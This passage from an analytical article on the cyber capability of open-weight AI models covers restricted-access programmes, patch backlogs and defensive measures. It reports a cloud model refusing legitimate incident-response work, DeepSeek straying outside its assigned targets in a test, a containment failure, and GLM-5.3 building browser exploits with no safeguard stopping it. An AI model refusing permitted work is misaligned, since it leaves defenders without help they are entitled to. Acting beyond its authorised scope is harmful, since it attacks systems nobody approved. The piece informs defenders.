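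Overall estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also differ. The Straits Times reports a US government estimate of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from several cyber tests. Counted back from August, a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview.

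The window closed near the early end of the forecast for exploit writing, but it probably stayed open longer for whole intrusions. Fasano and colleagues write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their evidence supports this for exploits but not for every stage of an attack.

Newer tests have found smaller gaps between open and closed models on some tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by A Security, an Israeli company, on web applications built for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models. Each application set contained only 14 flaws, so the two scores differ by one flaw. In tests by Vals, another evaluation company, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of hacking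 tasks and Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, completed 81%. Those tasks involved following multistep instructions, which is easier than planning an attack.

Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027, assuming a lag of four to six months. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, so comparable models would arrive between January and March with that lag, or between March and July with the longer lags of 2025.

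The forecast also depends on developers choosing to publish such models. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and China has proposed export controls on AI that generates malware. Neither would necessarily prevent the release of a model as capable as Astra. The Chinese controls are still a draft, and publishing Astra's equal wouldn't extend the frontier if closed models are well ahead of Astra by then.

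### What defenders did with the head start

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations. It wanted participants to repair their code before similar models became widely available. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

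Repairs have been much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had gone to the software's maintainers:

217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

The ledger may not yet show every fix, so the true share of flaws fixed could be higher. But even if maintainers had fixed four times as many, more than 80% would still have been open over two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

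Maintainers also have to deal with reports from everyone else. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, so a defender who can predict which flaws they will choose can safely postpone fixing many of the others. But because that share has held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to roughly 1,400. That count includes only known exploitation.

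A fix also has to reach the machines that need it, which jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* argues is harder than writing the fix. A repaired version of Linux does not protect a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012. Engineers often need physical access to critical systems, or have to update them in stages to avoid an outage.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone who only visited the attacker's web page could lose files from their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards,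 including Z.ai's, interrupted the work.

The $1,000 figure understates the difficulty of the Firefox work, on which the researchers spent over $100,000, including the cost of a realistic test environment and early experiments. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed, though they think better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded.

Both browsers now send out updates every week. If fixes become public at an even rate through the week and all reach users at the end of it, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could finish before the update for five out of every seven fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would help less with software whose code is not public, because models are also getting better at working out what changed by comparing the finished program before and after an update.

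### Restricted access and its critics

Developers can extend the head start by giving vetted defenders more help than they give the public, as OpenAI does by loosening Astra's safeguards for them. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders early access to strong models and reserves the most capable cyber model for trusted partners. In June, OpenAI made its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

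Anthropic also requires organisations to register before they can use its strongest models for security work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted partners only a two-week head start with GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too.

Some security professionals think restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. His main example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. The company's usual cloud model refused to help with the investigation, so staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face could switch quickly because it hosts open-weight models, but most organisations couldn't. Bianco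 advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready.

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that can attack. They would grade each agent by ability and confine the most capable to isolated, audited cyber ranges. The agents' successful attacks would then help train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. They argue that many small organisations have been safe because a skilled intruder's time was too expensive to spend on them, and that AI agents remove that protection.

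The paper, published in February 2026, also considers the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable agents. It answers that criminals adopted early phishing kits, despite the kits' faults, because they were cheap to use on a large scale. That answer has held up reasonably well, given the logs found in June of an attacker using Claude Code and DeepSeek together.

These objections narrow the case for restricted access but don't defeat it. An organisation that gets vetted before an incident can avoid much of Bianco's penalty and doesn't have to search for another model during a crisis. Many small teams are left out, as Z.ai's criticism implies, but that is a reason to vet more of them, not to publish everything. Keeping the strongest models from attackers for a few months still helps if defenders use that time for repairs. The Glasswing ledger suggests that funding maintainers might help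 more than giving defenders earlier access to a model to find more flaws.

How much defenders gain from the restricted models is also uncertain. Axios reports that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without them, and that the security firm Aisle claims its own system beats Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so its claim needs independent testing.

Zhuo and colleagues' proposal depends on containment, which failed at OpenAI in July. Anyone who builds attack agents for defence would need much better isolation than OpenAI had then.

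Defenders who use open-weight models also need to check how well they follow instructions. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed outside at least 4.5% of its assigned leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. A criminal might not care, but a company testing a client's network could attack systems it had no permission to touch. Irregular advises organisations to test whether a model keeps to its restrictions before giving it more access or independence.

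### Measures that hold whatever model the attacker uses

Some protections work equally well whether or not the attacker's model has safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh's first recommendation is to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there and put the rest behind a company login system or private network. Organisations also need an up-to-date list of what is connected and who is responsible for it. An attacker on the internet can't directly attack a server that isn't reachable from there, though one already inside the network might.

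Passkeys replace passwords with a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine website, so even if a model writes a convincing phishing email, the victim has no password to give away. Tested backups let an organisation recover its data after an intruder encrypts or deletes it, if the intruder can't reach the backups too.

Fast patching helps against published flaws but not against zero-days. Haigh's target of patching within hours instead of days makes sense when GLM-5.3 could build an exploit in 12 hours, but some operators can't update their equipment that quickly. Haigh adds that until owners replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, they should assume an intruder may already be inside.

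Organisations also have to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. They need to watch continuously for signs of intrusion and practise cutting off a compromised machine while keeping essential services running. Administrator accounts need particular protection, because whoever controls one can often reach the rest of the network.

Several independent barriers are better than one for the same reason. In one of the Firefox attacks, GLM-5.3 gained the ability to read and change the browser's memory, but other protections still blocked access to the target file, so it had to add more stages to the attack. Every attack on the most recent versions relied on an extra, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attacker will have to find another way past that barrier, whatever model they use.
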